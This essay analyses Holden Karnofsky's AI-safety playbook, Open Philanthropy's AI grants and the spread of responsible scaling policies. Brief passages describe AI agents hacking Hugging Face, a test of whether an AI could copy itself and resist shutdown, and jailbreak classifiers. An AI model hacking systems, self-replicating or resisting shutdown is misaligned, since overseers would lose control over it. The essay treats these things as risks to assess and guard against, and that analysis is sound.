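The same measure is worth about 20 times as much when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1%. This is why pessimists tend to look for a breakthrough or a drastic plan, while Karnofsky was content with measures that help a little. He also found his own view more stressful, because if success is neither assured nor hopeless, each person's work may affect the result.

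Wiblin suggested that if Yudkowsky and Karnofsky each have a 50% chance of being right, people should act as if Karnofsky is right, because little they do will matter otherwise. Karnofsky accepted this at those odds but found the reasoning slightly suspicious, and he agreed with Yudkowsky that people should plan for the world they think they are in. Someone who is 98% sure that small measures will fail may do better to take a gamble that could succeed in that 98% of cases, if one exists. Karnofsky did not need Wiblin's argument himself, since he thought Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom was much more likely to be unjustified than justified.

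One LessWrong commenter supported the playbook for another reason, which was that people may learn from a disaster before they suffer an irreversible catastrophe. The commenter argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped bring about arms control, which has so far helped prevent an all-out nuclear war. On this view, nobody needs the whole answer in advance. The argument works only if AI advances slowly enough for governments to react, and if the first AI that could cause a disaster cannot also stop people from responding.

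### Wisdom and central planning

Another LessWrong commenter objected that the playbook did not address wisdom. The commenter argued that aligned AI of roughly human ability might be much better at inventing technology than at philosophy, safety research or helping people cooperate. It would then create opportunities for terrible mistakes faster than people learned to avoid them. The commenter wanted research on making AI better at philosophy.

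The commenter who had mentioned Hiroshima doubted that philosophy was what people lacked. The commenter argued that wars happen because people believe they are competing for limited resources, so making everyone richer and finding agreements that benefit both sides would do more to prevent them than philosophy would. The critic replied that Russia and Ukraine had plenty of natural resources and falling populations, and that trade with Europe had not stopped Russia from invading. The commenter conceded that prosperity does not guarantee peace.

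Karnofsky agreed that the worry about wisdom was a major one. He had focused on misalignment because he expected his LessWrong readers to focus on it, and he thought adapted versions of his four categories could help with wisdom too. This is easiest to imagine for a careful company, which could train its AI to reason well about ethics and politics even if customers did not ask for it. It is much harder to see how security would help. Karnofsky had raised this issue himself in January, when he hoped that people would use early AI to find the truth, but neither of his lists of levers included a way to bring this about.

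By May 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum was arguing that AI safety needed a centralised plan. The case for one is that separate groups can leave gaps. Each may assume someone else is working on security, or a government may adopt a safety standard before anyone has developed tests for it. Karnofsky's playbook describes which work is useful, but does not make anyone responsible for finding the gaps.

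A central plan would need an author whom companies, governments and researchers were all willing to follow, and an error in the plan would affect all of them. Some researchers favour building the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, then agreeing on an international halt. If the major powers refuse to join, much of that effort may achieve little, whereas a company would still benefit from having improved its own security. Karnofsky claimed only that the playbook was about as much of a plan as people needed "for the time being". He left room for a proper plan later, when people knew more about which measures worked.

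### Two estimates of Magma's chances

Two outside researchers estimated the chance that Magma, the careful company in Karnofsky's September 2022 scenario, would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. They then estimated how much the existing work on AI risk contributed to that chance by imagining that half of the people doing the work disappeared, counting the most talented people more heavily. They used the effect of this loss as a guide to the effect of doubling the effort, which they found harder to imagine.

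The researchers made separate forecasts and judged success by different standards. He thought Magma would eventually need an AI with such good values that people could safely give it control of the future, while she assumed that an AI that does what people intend would be enough.

| What success requires | Chance that Magma avoids catastrophe | Share of that chance lost if half the effort disappeared |
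|---|---|---|
| AI with good values of its own | 25% (range 10–50%) | 3% (range 0.5–10%) |
| AI that does what people intend | 56% (range 42–78%) | 0.4% (range 0.1–2%) |

The ranges show where each researcher's estimate might end up after a few months of full-time thought. They do not cover every possible flaw in the method.

He reached 25% by adding up four ways that Magma might succeed. He gave 10% to an unforeseen theoretical insight, and 5% each to a theory of how intelligent agents work, a makeshift method that turned out to be enough, and using AI to find and change another AI's aims. She began with a 10–60% chance that AI would do what people intended without months of extra work. If it did not, she thought Magma had an even chance of getting useful AI assistants. It would have a 50–90% chance of fixing the problem with them and a 10% chance without them. The midpoints of her ranges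 give about 61%, close to the 56% from her full calculation.

The estimates in the last column are small. If half the effort disappeared, his 25% would fall to 24.25%, and her 56% to about 55.8%. He thought success depended mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody can change. Even so, three-quarters of a percentage point is a lot when failure would mean an existential catastrophe.

These figures challenge "Success without dignity". Both forecasts are in the range where improving the odds should matter most, but neither researcher expected the existing effort to improve them very much. Karnofsky's argument shows that a given improvement is more valuable when success is uncertain, but not that another hundred researchers would produce one.

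The estimates are also little help in deciding whether those researchers should work on alignment, since the imaginary loss affects every kind of work on AI risk equally. They leave out some of the value of the other levers, because Magma starts with at least six months to make its AI safe. The more pessimistic researcher said he might be much more pessimistic about a company without that time.

Suppose he would give such a company only a 10% chance of success. If better security and fewer races made it 10 percentage points more likely that the leading company had Magma's advantages, the overall chance of success would rise by 1.5 points (0.10 × 15). That is twice the loss he expected if half of all the people working on AI risk disappeared from Magma's scenario. The 10% figures are invented, but they show how work outside alignment could matter more than the forecasts suggest, even for someone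 who thinks alignment decides the outcome.

The two researchers also argued for more cooperation than Karnofsky's scenario included. Alignment depends partly on luck, so the company that spends the most on safety may not end up with the safest AI. In their example, one company has a 10% chance of aligning its AI and a rival has a 4% chance. If the first company tests its AI well, its estimate will usually fall below 4%, because the AI is probably misaligned. The company should then prefer to give its rival a chance, but it can do so safely only if the two have already agreed to release whichever AI proves safer.

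## What Open Philanthropy funded before and after the lists

Open Philanthropy's grants are a good place to look for signs that anyone acted on Karnofsky's lists. The lists may have led Open Philanthropy to fund new kinds of work, or may have described work it was already funding. The lists and the grants may also both have come from ideas Karnofsky and his colleagues had in common.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the organisation had made more than 310 AI grants worth over $450 million by early 2025. Its AI programme was six years old when the first list came out. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis written for a work trial at the research group Epoch, covers 107 grants from 2015 to 2021. Over that period, annual spending rose by an average of about $9.3 million a year after inflation, but the yearly totals were so uneven that the rise could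 plausibly have been chance (p = 0.114). Very large grants to OpenAI and a think tank at Georgetown University help explain the unevenness.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

*OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. As part of the agreement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

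Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped to learn more about the field and get to know top researchers.

This is close to the case for helping a careful AI company, which Karnofsky first listed in June 2023. In explaining the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy also made an early case for selective information sharing. OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy disagreed because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI had moved closer to this view.

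The grant drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money mattered little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, namely the public support of a funder known for its concern about safety. The objection was more awkward because two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

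Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. It also pointed out that OpenAI had other significant sources of money, so the grant would not make OpenAI too dependent on one funder. That is a reasonable defence of the grant's size, but it supports Hoffman's suspicion that OpenAI did not badly need the money. An answer in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, also supports this suspicion. According to the answer, Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder, had treated the offer of a board seat as a friendly invitation and would not have minded a refusal.

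A commenter in the same discussion thought Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but admitted that it is hard to know what would have happened without him. The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. If that is right, the grant probably did less harm than its harshest critics believe, but it is also harder to credit with much good. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves people less time to prepare.

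### Policy grants and the fear of backfiring

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made an even larger grant, $55 million over five years, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET gives American policymakers technical advice on AI and other new technologies. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community.

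The reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* resemble the caution frame that Karnofsky described two years later. Open Philanthropy thought that national security policymakers often cared too much about having the best technology. Superior technology does not prevent accidents, and single-minded pursuit of it could set off an arms race or tempt a country to strike first. Good advice might help governments understand this before making large decisions about AI.

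Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. Karnofsky gave a similar reason in September 2022 for not pushing for a regulator yet. Open Philanthropy made two more grants to CSET in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, one month before the first list. These brought CSET's total to about $101.9 million, though CSET put the August grant at $42 million. Together, CSET and OpenAI received about $132 million, up to 29% of everything the AI programme had given by early 2025.

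In 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant and later directed the governance programme, described the thinking behind such grants in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. His main difficulty was "sign uncertainty", or not knowing whether achieving a goal would make the world better or worse. For example, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or they might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

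He used a calculation to show why this matters to a funder. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. A second grant with the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm is worth only 20 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). A funder can therefore accept many grants that may achieve nothing, but should be much more wary of grants that may do harm.

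Muehlhauser responded by funding four kinds of work:

- research on how AI may develop and which goals would be good to achieve
- research and advocacy for goals that already seemed good, such as better ways to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems
- scholarships, career advice and other help for people entering the field
- training and advice for governments and companies

Karnofsky used almost the same rule for his 2021 list, that an action should look good in both frames. Two of his entries, strategic clarity and community building, closely match Muehlhauser's first and third kinds of work. Muehlhauser had also used similar examples, asking whether faster AI development would make governments more cooperative or leave too little time for safety.

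Open Philanthropy was already funding a good deal of AI governance work before it had anything like the December 2022 list of levers. In the 2020 account, Muehlhauser wrote that it had no concrete list of goals to pursue in this area, because its expectations about their effects kept changing. He could name 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it had made at least partly for their effect on governance, 17 of them in 2020. By his rough guess, 22 of the 37 were almost entirely for governance.

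### Early alignment grants

Open Philanthropy also made early grants for alignment research. In October 2017 its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years for the institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2021 it recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation. Another $10.7 million over 18 months followed in August 2022, and a later grant added $5.3 million.

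These grants paid for organisations more than for particular projects, so their value depends on what the organisations learned to do. Redwood became useful in a way nobody could have specified in 2021. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then brought in Redwood as one of two key outside organisations, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

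Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, which does research and work to build the field, $5.16 million in November 2022, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Less than a year later, it gave the center about $1.87 million to cover roughly one more year, according to *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*. An exit grant is a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other donors.

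### How the shares changed

Most of the 2022 grants came before the December 2022 list, so they are a useful baseline. Forty-seven grants that Open Philanthropy dated to 2022 in its AI focus area total about $72.3 million, and 41 of the newest AI grants in mid-2025 total about $53.7 million. The later group combines grants listed by Open Philanthropy with 16 listed by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money. Ten of those 16 are the June grants in *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, and the other six are from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

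The categories below are based on grant titles, and each grant counts towards only one. Training for alignment researchers counts as alignment. Governance includes policy research, advocacy and training for government jobs, so it is much broader than what Karnofsky called standards and monitoring.

| Kind of work | 47 grants from 2022 | 41 newest grants in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and training | $45.1 million (62%) | $10.9 million (20%) |
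| Tests and studies of AI abilities and behaviour | None by title | $4.8 million (9%) |
| Forecasts and data on AI progress | $15.6 million (22%) | $7.7 million (14%) |
| Governance and policy | $11.1 million (15%) | $29.4 million (55%) |
| Information security | None by title | $0.2 million (less than 1%) |
| Other | $0.4 million (1%) | $0.7 million (1%) |

Single grants have a large effect on these shares, so the apparent shift of most of Open Philanthropy's money from alignment to the other levers may be misleading. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $13.3 million in 2022 for research on AI trends. Without that grant, alignment's share for 2022 would be 76% instead of 62%. Muehlhauser had classed an earlier MIT grant as almost entirely governance, and if the 2022 grant belongs there too, governance's share rises from 15% to 34%.

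The 2025 shares are even less stable. In June, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, received a $25.6 million grant, more than all ten of that month's grants in the AI focus area combined. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under global catastrophic risks, so it is not in the table. Including it would lower governance's share from 55% to 37%.

The table's largest omission is a $40 million call for proposals on technical AI safety, which was open in early 2025. If all of that money went to alignment research and none of it is in the table yet, alignment's share would rise from 20% to 54%. The table shows that governance and testing were receiving substantial money by 2025, but alignment may still have been the best-funded lever.

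### The turn to testing

The clearest change came in 2024, in threat assessment. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post on LessWrong, divided Open Philanthropy's AI grants into policy and non-policy work, then sorted the non-policy grants by topic. It counted about $28 million for technical safety in 2024, up to when the post was written. About 68% of this paid for evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do or how they behave. Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

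| Year | Technical safety grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The post's figures are based mostly on grant names, and its author expected some errors. The 2022 figure also seems to include forecasting, so it may contain the large MIT grant. Even without that grant, the fall from 2022 to 2024 would be about 78%. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* gives a total of roughly $25 million for its technical safety team, close to the post's estimate.

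The author worried that evaluations might show exactly when a frightening AI had appeared without stopping anyone from building it or leading anyone to act. Karnofsky's lists help address this worry, because evaluations become more useful once companies or governments have agreed to act on a bad result. The worry is still a good reason to fund standards alongside evaluations.

Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a more practical reason for the low spending. The organisation had too few people able to assess technical proposals and had trouble hiring more. It had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra began making grants in November 2022 and was for a time the only person there working mainly on technical research grants.

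Open Philanthropy had so few staff that a single call for proposals on one subject could determine most of a year's technical spending. The fall in spending therefore does not show that it had decided alignment research mattered less.

### Calls for proposals and rapid growth

By early 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for technical safety research, better evaluations of AI abilities and work on AI governance. The evaluations call covered tests relevant to global catastrophes, the science of testing and ways for outsiders to get access to AI systems. The governance call included policies for leading AI companies, international governance and threat modelling (working out in detail how a catastrophe could happen). Another governance call, in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, had a deadline of 25 January 2026.

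Several grants fit particular levers well:

| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Closest lever |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley, for a test of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks | $3,390,000 | Threat assessment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, for defining and forecasting "tripwire" tests | $358,850 | Threat assessment, standards and monitoring |
| AI Standards Lab, for standards and ways to manage risk | $200,000 | Standards and monitoring |
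| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, for secure audits of AI | $615,000 | Standards and monitoring |
| Safe AI Forum, for AI policy | $1,167,513 | Standards and monitoring, loosely |
| Conjecture, for a cybersecurity bootcamp | $223,134 | Information security |
| Meridian, for research on misalignment that emerges during training | $396,000 | Alignment |

The forecasting and policy grants appear in Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*, and the standards grant appears in its *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*. A tripwire is an ability that would call for stronger precautions once an AI had it. The Illinois project uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might use one to show that its model had passed a test without handing over the model. Such research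 could help rivals check each other's projects, as Karnofsky hoped in December 2022.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen, the president, explained the programme's strategy in 2025 in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which divides the work into three parts. "Visibility" means finding out what AI systems can do, "safeguards" are technical and political measures that reduce the danger, and "capacity" means having enough capable people and organisations. Karnofsky's levers fit easily into the first two. Threat assessment makes up most of visibility, while alignment, information security and standards are all safeguards. Capacity resembles community building, which was on his 2021 list but not on his later lists of levers.

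Berger and Oehlsen thought it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage" over authoritarian countries, a part of the strategy that is harder to find in Karnofsky's lists. In 2021 Karnofsky had treated that goal as disputed. One of the 2025 grants gave the Institute for Security and Technology $240,597 to work on export controls for AI chips, which can slow a rival country. By that year Karnofsky was calling an American lead a legitimate goal, so he and his former colleagues had moved in the same direction.

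The amounts then grew very quickly. The figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cover technical safety, security and building the field:

| Year | Amount committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover much more than the technical team's spending, which was $25 million in 2024, so the figures cannot form one series. The totals are also not broken down by lever, so they do not show how much went to protecting model weights, for instance, which Berger and Oehlsen include among the research they find valuable.

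### Did the lists lead the money?

Open Philanthropy had funded at least a small amount of work related to each of the main levers before Karnofsky published his lists, which suggests that the lists did not introduce it to these levers.

| Lever | First appearance on a list | Earlier grant for related work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | September 2021 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017 |
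| Threat assessment | September 2022 | Research on gaining high assurance in AI, 2020 |
| Avoiding races | September 2022 | CSET, 2019, partly because of the danger of an arms race |
| Standards and monitoring | September 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI standards, April 2022 |
| Information security | September 2022 | Georgetown fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, December 2021 |
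| A successful, careful AI company | June 2023 | OpenAI, 2017 |

Some of these precedents are weak. The standards grant was only $210,000. Open Philanthropy gave $246,564 for the Georgetown fellowship so that fellows could study cybersecurity policy, but such study does little to stop a thief from copying a company's AI. A funder can also make small grants in an area for years before someone persuades it to take the area seriously.

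Threat assessment is the best candidate for that kind of influence. In July 2023 Karnofsky, who still worked at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that it was the work most in need of more people, and in 2024 about two-thirds of the technical grants went to evaluations. But many other people were becoming interested in evaluations at the same time. As AI systems improved, there was also more to test, so a funder would have had good reason to pay for evaluations without reading his lists.

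Information security, however, received less than 1% of the money in the mid-2025 grants, even though Karnofsky thought it was neglected in 2023. General grants to research groups may pay for security work that their titles don't mention, and companies pay for much of their own security. Even so, a funder following the June 2023 playbook closely would probably have made more grants with security in their titles.

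Open Philanthropy presented a list of key writings by its staff that included Karnofsky's Cold Takes posts on AI, his 2016 explanation of transformative AI, and essays by Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* is a later version. The original list shows that Open Philanthropy thought Karnofsky's essays were worth reading, but not that his ideas determined any grant.

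Berger and Oehlsen do not mention the lists when they describe the strategy. They explain the caution of the early years by quoting Muehlhauser's 2020 questions about regulation and faster development. In the statements discussed here, no staff member credits a list with a grant. Favaloro explained the low technical spending in terms of hiring and the supply of good projects. Open Philanthropy said in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that turbulent conditions over the previous couple of years had led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks.

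Staff might act on Karnofsky's views without citing them, especially while he was in charge. His formal authority was greatest before the lists and ended before the largest grants:

| Period | Karnofsky's position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Executive director | The OpenAI grant |
| 2021 to 2022 | Co-CEO | The first lists, and large grants to CSET and Redwood |
| 2023 to 2024 | Left the co-CEO post and became director of AI strategy | The June 2023 playbook and the turn to evaluations |
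| After 2024 | No post at the organisation | The three calls of early 2025 and the growth of 2025 and 2026 |

Karnofsky's job titles come from a newsletter in which Open Philanthropy announced his departure. We cannot tell from the titles alone which grants he approved or whether he chose to fund evaluations, though as director of AI strategy he could presumably shape the programme's aims. Other people investigated several of the most important grants. Nick Beckstead investigated the one to Redwood, and Muehlhauser the one to CSET.

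The grantmakers also contributed ideas to the lists. Karnofsky thanked Muehlhauser for comments on the September 2022 scenario. Cotra, who was making technical grants by the time the December list came out, supplied the name Magma and the story of the child who inherits a company.

The lists and the grants most likely grew out of the same conversations. Karnofsky stated the shared ideas more clearly, and he may have helped turn attention to testing. The main evidence for that influence is that the grants followed his remarks, which is weak evidence because many other things were changing at the time. There is no good evidence that any grant would have gone to a different recipient if he had not published the lists.

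### The funder's influence on policy

Muehlhauser began his 2020 account of governance grants with a success he hoped to repeat. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for research on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. One of the researchers, Ash Carter, then helped draft a law under which the United States paid to dismantle Soviet weapons and secure nuclear material. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

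This is a good example of how much a foundation can achieve with research. It also shows why someone might object to the method, since foundations paid for the research, a foundation president arranged the meeting and one of the researchers helped write the law. Few people objected in 1991, because almost everyone wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. People disagree much more about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and someone who doubts it could fairly ask why one wealthy couple's foundation should have so much say in what governments hear.

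The objection has some force in the case of CSET. Open Philanthropy supplied the money to start it and hoped it would train people for important policy jobs. Helen Toner, a member of the founding team, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. This does not show that CSET's research is biased, and its staff included people with long careers in intelligence, defence and law. But a funder can influence policy more easily through people who already share its concerns, even if it never tells them what to write.

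The funder has also become more willing to support regulation than it was when it set up CSET. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen listed work they valued, including proposals such as California's SB 53 to make large AI developers adopt safety practices. They did not say which of these efforts they had funded.

Berger and Oehlsen replied to critics that Open Philanthropy funds people who disagree. They gave the example of two papers, both from groups it had funded, on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had also held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to one that strongly challenged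 them.

This is evidence that a grantee can contradict the funder and keep its support. It is weaker evidence that the funder supports a wide range of questions, because both groups were studying whether AI increases the risk of a biological attack, which the funder already considered important. Someone who thought ordinary harms from AI deserved most of the attention would find less support, because Berger and Oehlsen focus on the worst cases and often consider rules against smaller harms too restrictive.

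They also want AI safety to keep the support of both American parties, and they point out that it now faces well-financed opponents. The existence of these opponents weakens the charge that one foundation dominates the debate. Whether the foundation's influence is good is still an open question, since two rich groups can argue over a policy while people without money go unheard.

### Dependence on one funder

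Concentrated funding can do harm even if the funder's judgement is excellent. When Open Philanthropy had only one person working mainly on technical research grants, a promising project could be delayed because that person was busy. The Epoch work-trial analysis and the LessWrong post both used its grants as a guide to the field and treated it as a major funder. A research group that loses its support may have few other funders to turn to, so even a year's exit grant leaves little time to find a replacement.

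In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2024) said that he was meeting a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded and why. He wrote that it had limited money, staff and knowledge, and declined most of the opportunities it saw for many different reasons. A rejection should therefore not be taken as a judgement of the work's quality.

Muehlhauser's explanation fairly describes how the decisions are made, but when a large funder with expert staff turns a project down, a smaller donor without experts may still assume that the staff found something wrong. The explanation can reduce this problem only if the smaller donor hears it and has another way to judge the project.

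Outsiders also cannot see all of the grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking funding, bases its figures for Coefficient Giving on the published grants and notes that the total of the unpublished ones is unknown. Critics can trace much of the money through the public databases, but they would also need data on the unpublished grants to calculate the exact share that went to any lever.

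Berger and Oehlsen argued that new funders could play a critical role, and in a November 2025 newsletter Open Philanthropy (2025) announced a further essay on why AI safety needed more philanthropy. The organisation's new name reflected its hope of working with many donors. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that it had directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

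About a fifth of the money now comes from other donors, who still give through Coefficient Giving and rely on its staff to find and assess projects. Their money makes the field less dependent on one family's fortune, but it doesn't necessarily add a second opinion on which projects to fund. A research group that Coefficient Giving has rejected would gain more from a donor with its own grantmakers.

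## Standards and monitoring, 2023 to 2026

In his June 2023 playbook, Karnofsky described how a voluntary safety standard at a few AI companies might become law, and eventually a rule that the United States enforced on other countries. This expanded on a route he had sketched in December 2022. By the end of 2026, a dozen companies had written such standards and some governments had begun to demand them, but Anthropic had withdrawn the strictest promise in its own standard.

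### From a rough test to a law

Karnofsky's example of a standard starts with a test of whether an AI could survive and spread without human help. The AI counts as dangerous if, with access to its own weights, it could plausibly make thousands of copies of itself, control tens of millions of dollars and withstand an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. Its developer would then need strong evidence of security and alignment before releasing it or training a much bigger one. Outside experts would test the security by trying to break in. For alignment, the developer might publish its reasons for trusting the AI and invite public comment.

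Karnofsky assumed that a company could pick a lenient auditor, follow the letter of the standard while ignoring its purpose, or drop the standard whenever it liked as long as it admitted doing so. He thought several leading companies might still sign up, some sincerely and others for good publicity or to gain experience with rules they expected anyway. A company that refused would then start to look odd, especially if campaigners drew attention to its refusal.

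The standard would also create work for auditors and test designers. A government that decided to regulate AI could hire these people and copy their rules, which Karnofsky thought governments generally prefer to starting from scratch. Official auditors might then have wide discretion to declare an AI unsafe. Finally, the United States could enforce the rules abroad, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberattacks. Karnofsky thought people dismissed international standards too quickly because they assumed these required treaties, when the United States had often put pressure on other countries without a treaty.

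### The cage-free precedent

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his model for the spread of pledges was the campaign for farm animals. Many activists had been handing out vegan leaflets or protesting with fake blood, and probably hoped that governments would one day ban factory farming. Lewis Bollard, whom Open Philanthropy hired to work on the problem, preferred to go to companies directly. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to worry a company, and once a few companies had agreed, others quickly followed. Karnofsky guessed that companies had kept about half of the pledges, maybe more, and he considered this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

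Karnofsky said that pressuring companies to treat animals better worked only because they could do so cheaply. The equivalent in AI would be a precaution that makes a company's models safer without making the company lose the race. He thought there was a huge amount of work left to do to find such precautions, and that people who wanted to pressure AI companies tended to forget that work.

Karnofsky offered egg pledges as a similar model for AI standards, not an identical one. Egg pledges help a great many hens even if companies keep only half of them, but a single AI developer that breaks its pledge could release an AI that endangers everyone. Checking whether an AI is aligned is also harder than checking whether a hen is in a cage, because nobody yet has a reliable way to do it.

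Karnofsky argued that weak standards would help by making it more unpleasant for a company to release an AI it could not show to be safe. The company would risk bad publicity and unhappy employees, and possibly attention from regulators. Its leaders might then ask why alignment work was going so slowly, instead of pointing out that they had a big safety team. They might also settle for less capable models for a while. Anyone who found a good alignment method, inside or outside the companies, could expect to make a lot of money.

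Karnofsky took seriously the objection that standards would slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. In 2023 he hoped that the careless ones would have trouble hiring the best people. By 2025 he was less hopeful, and told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find it easier to recruit people who wanted to be at the frontier and win. Both effects may be real, since some researchers care about safety and others care about being first. But hiring trouble will only put pressure on companies that reject the standards if enough researchers care about safety.

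### If-then commitments and the first policies

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, on a standard that companies might actually adopt. They produced a set of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain precaution if its AI gains a certain ability. For example, if an AI can help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, its developer must make it hard to "jailbreak", or trick into answering requests it should refuse. A company's set of these commitments is called a responsible scaling policy, though some companies use other names.

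Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled three aims. He wanted companies to feel some urgency to get their precautions ready, because it would be embarrassing to miss a standard they had set themselves. He wanted governments to have practices they could copy. He also hoped for more agreement about which abilities were dangerous and whether AI systems had them. He wrote that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a main aim, although many people assumed it was.

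METR's introduction to the idea included an escape clause that let a company keep going if it thought its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. Level 3 deals mainly with the risk that people with fairly modest resources and expertise will use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more about the AI they would apply to.

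OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* noted that many companies agreed in 2024 to the Seoul commitments, which required them to write policies of this kind. By March 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

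This is close to the cascade Karnofsky predicted, although the count does not show why each company joined. Dario Amodei has described one kind of pressure. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked this approach but cautioned that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice whether or not it affected their choice.

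From the start, some supporters of such policies thought they would not be enough. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a sufficiently competent government would regulate AI immediately, and that company policies would make this easier by giving the government existing practices to learn from. Karnofsky also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies set for themselves.

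### What the policy changed at Anthropic

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and he has given the most detailed account of its effects. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's security team immediately said it needed more staff to meet the new requirements, and that the team got them.

Karnofsky's best example is protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block content about chemical and biological weapons. Using them involved many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, and someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have managed this without something very much like the policy, but he was unsure whether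 this work deserved so much effort.

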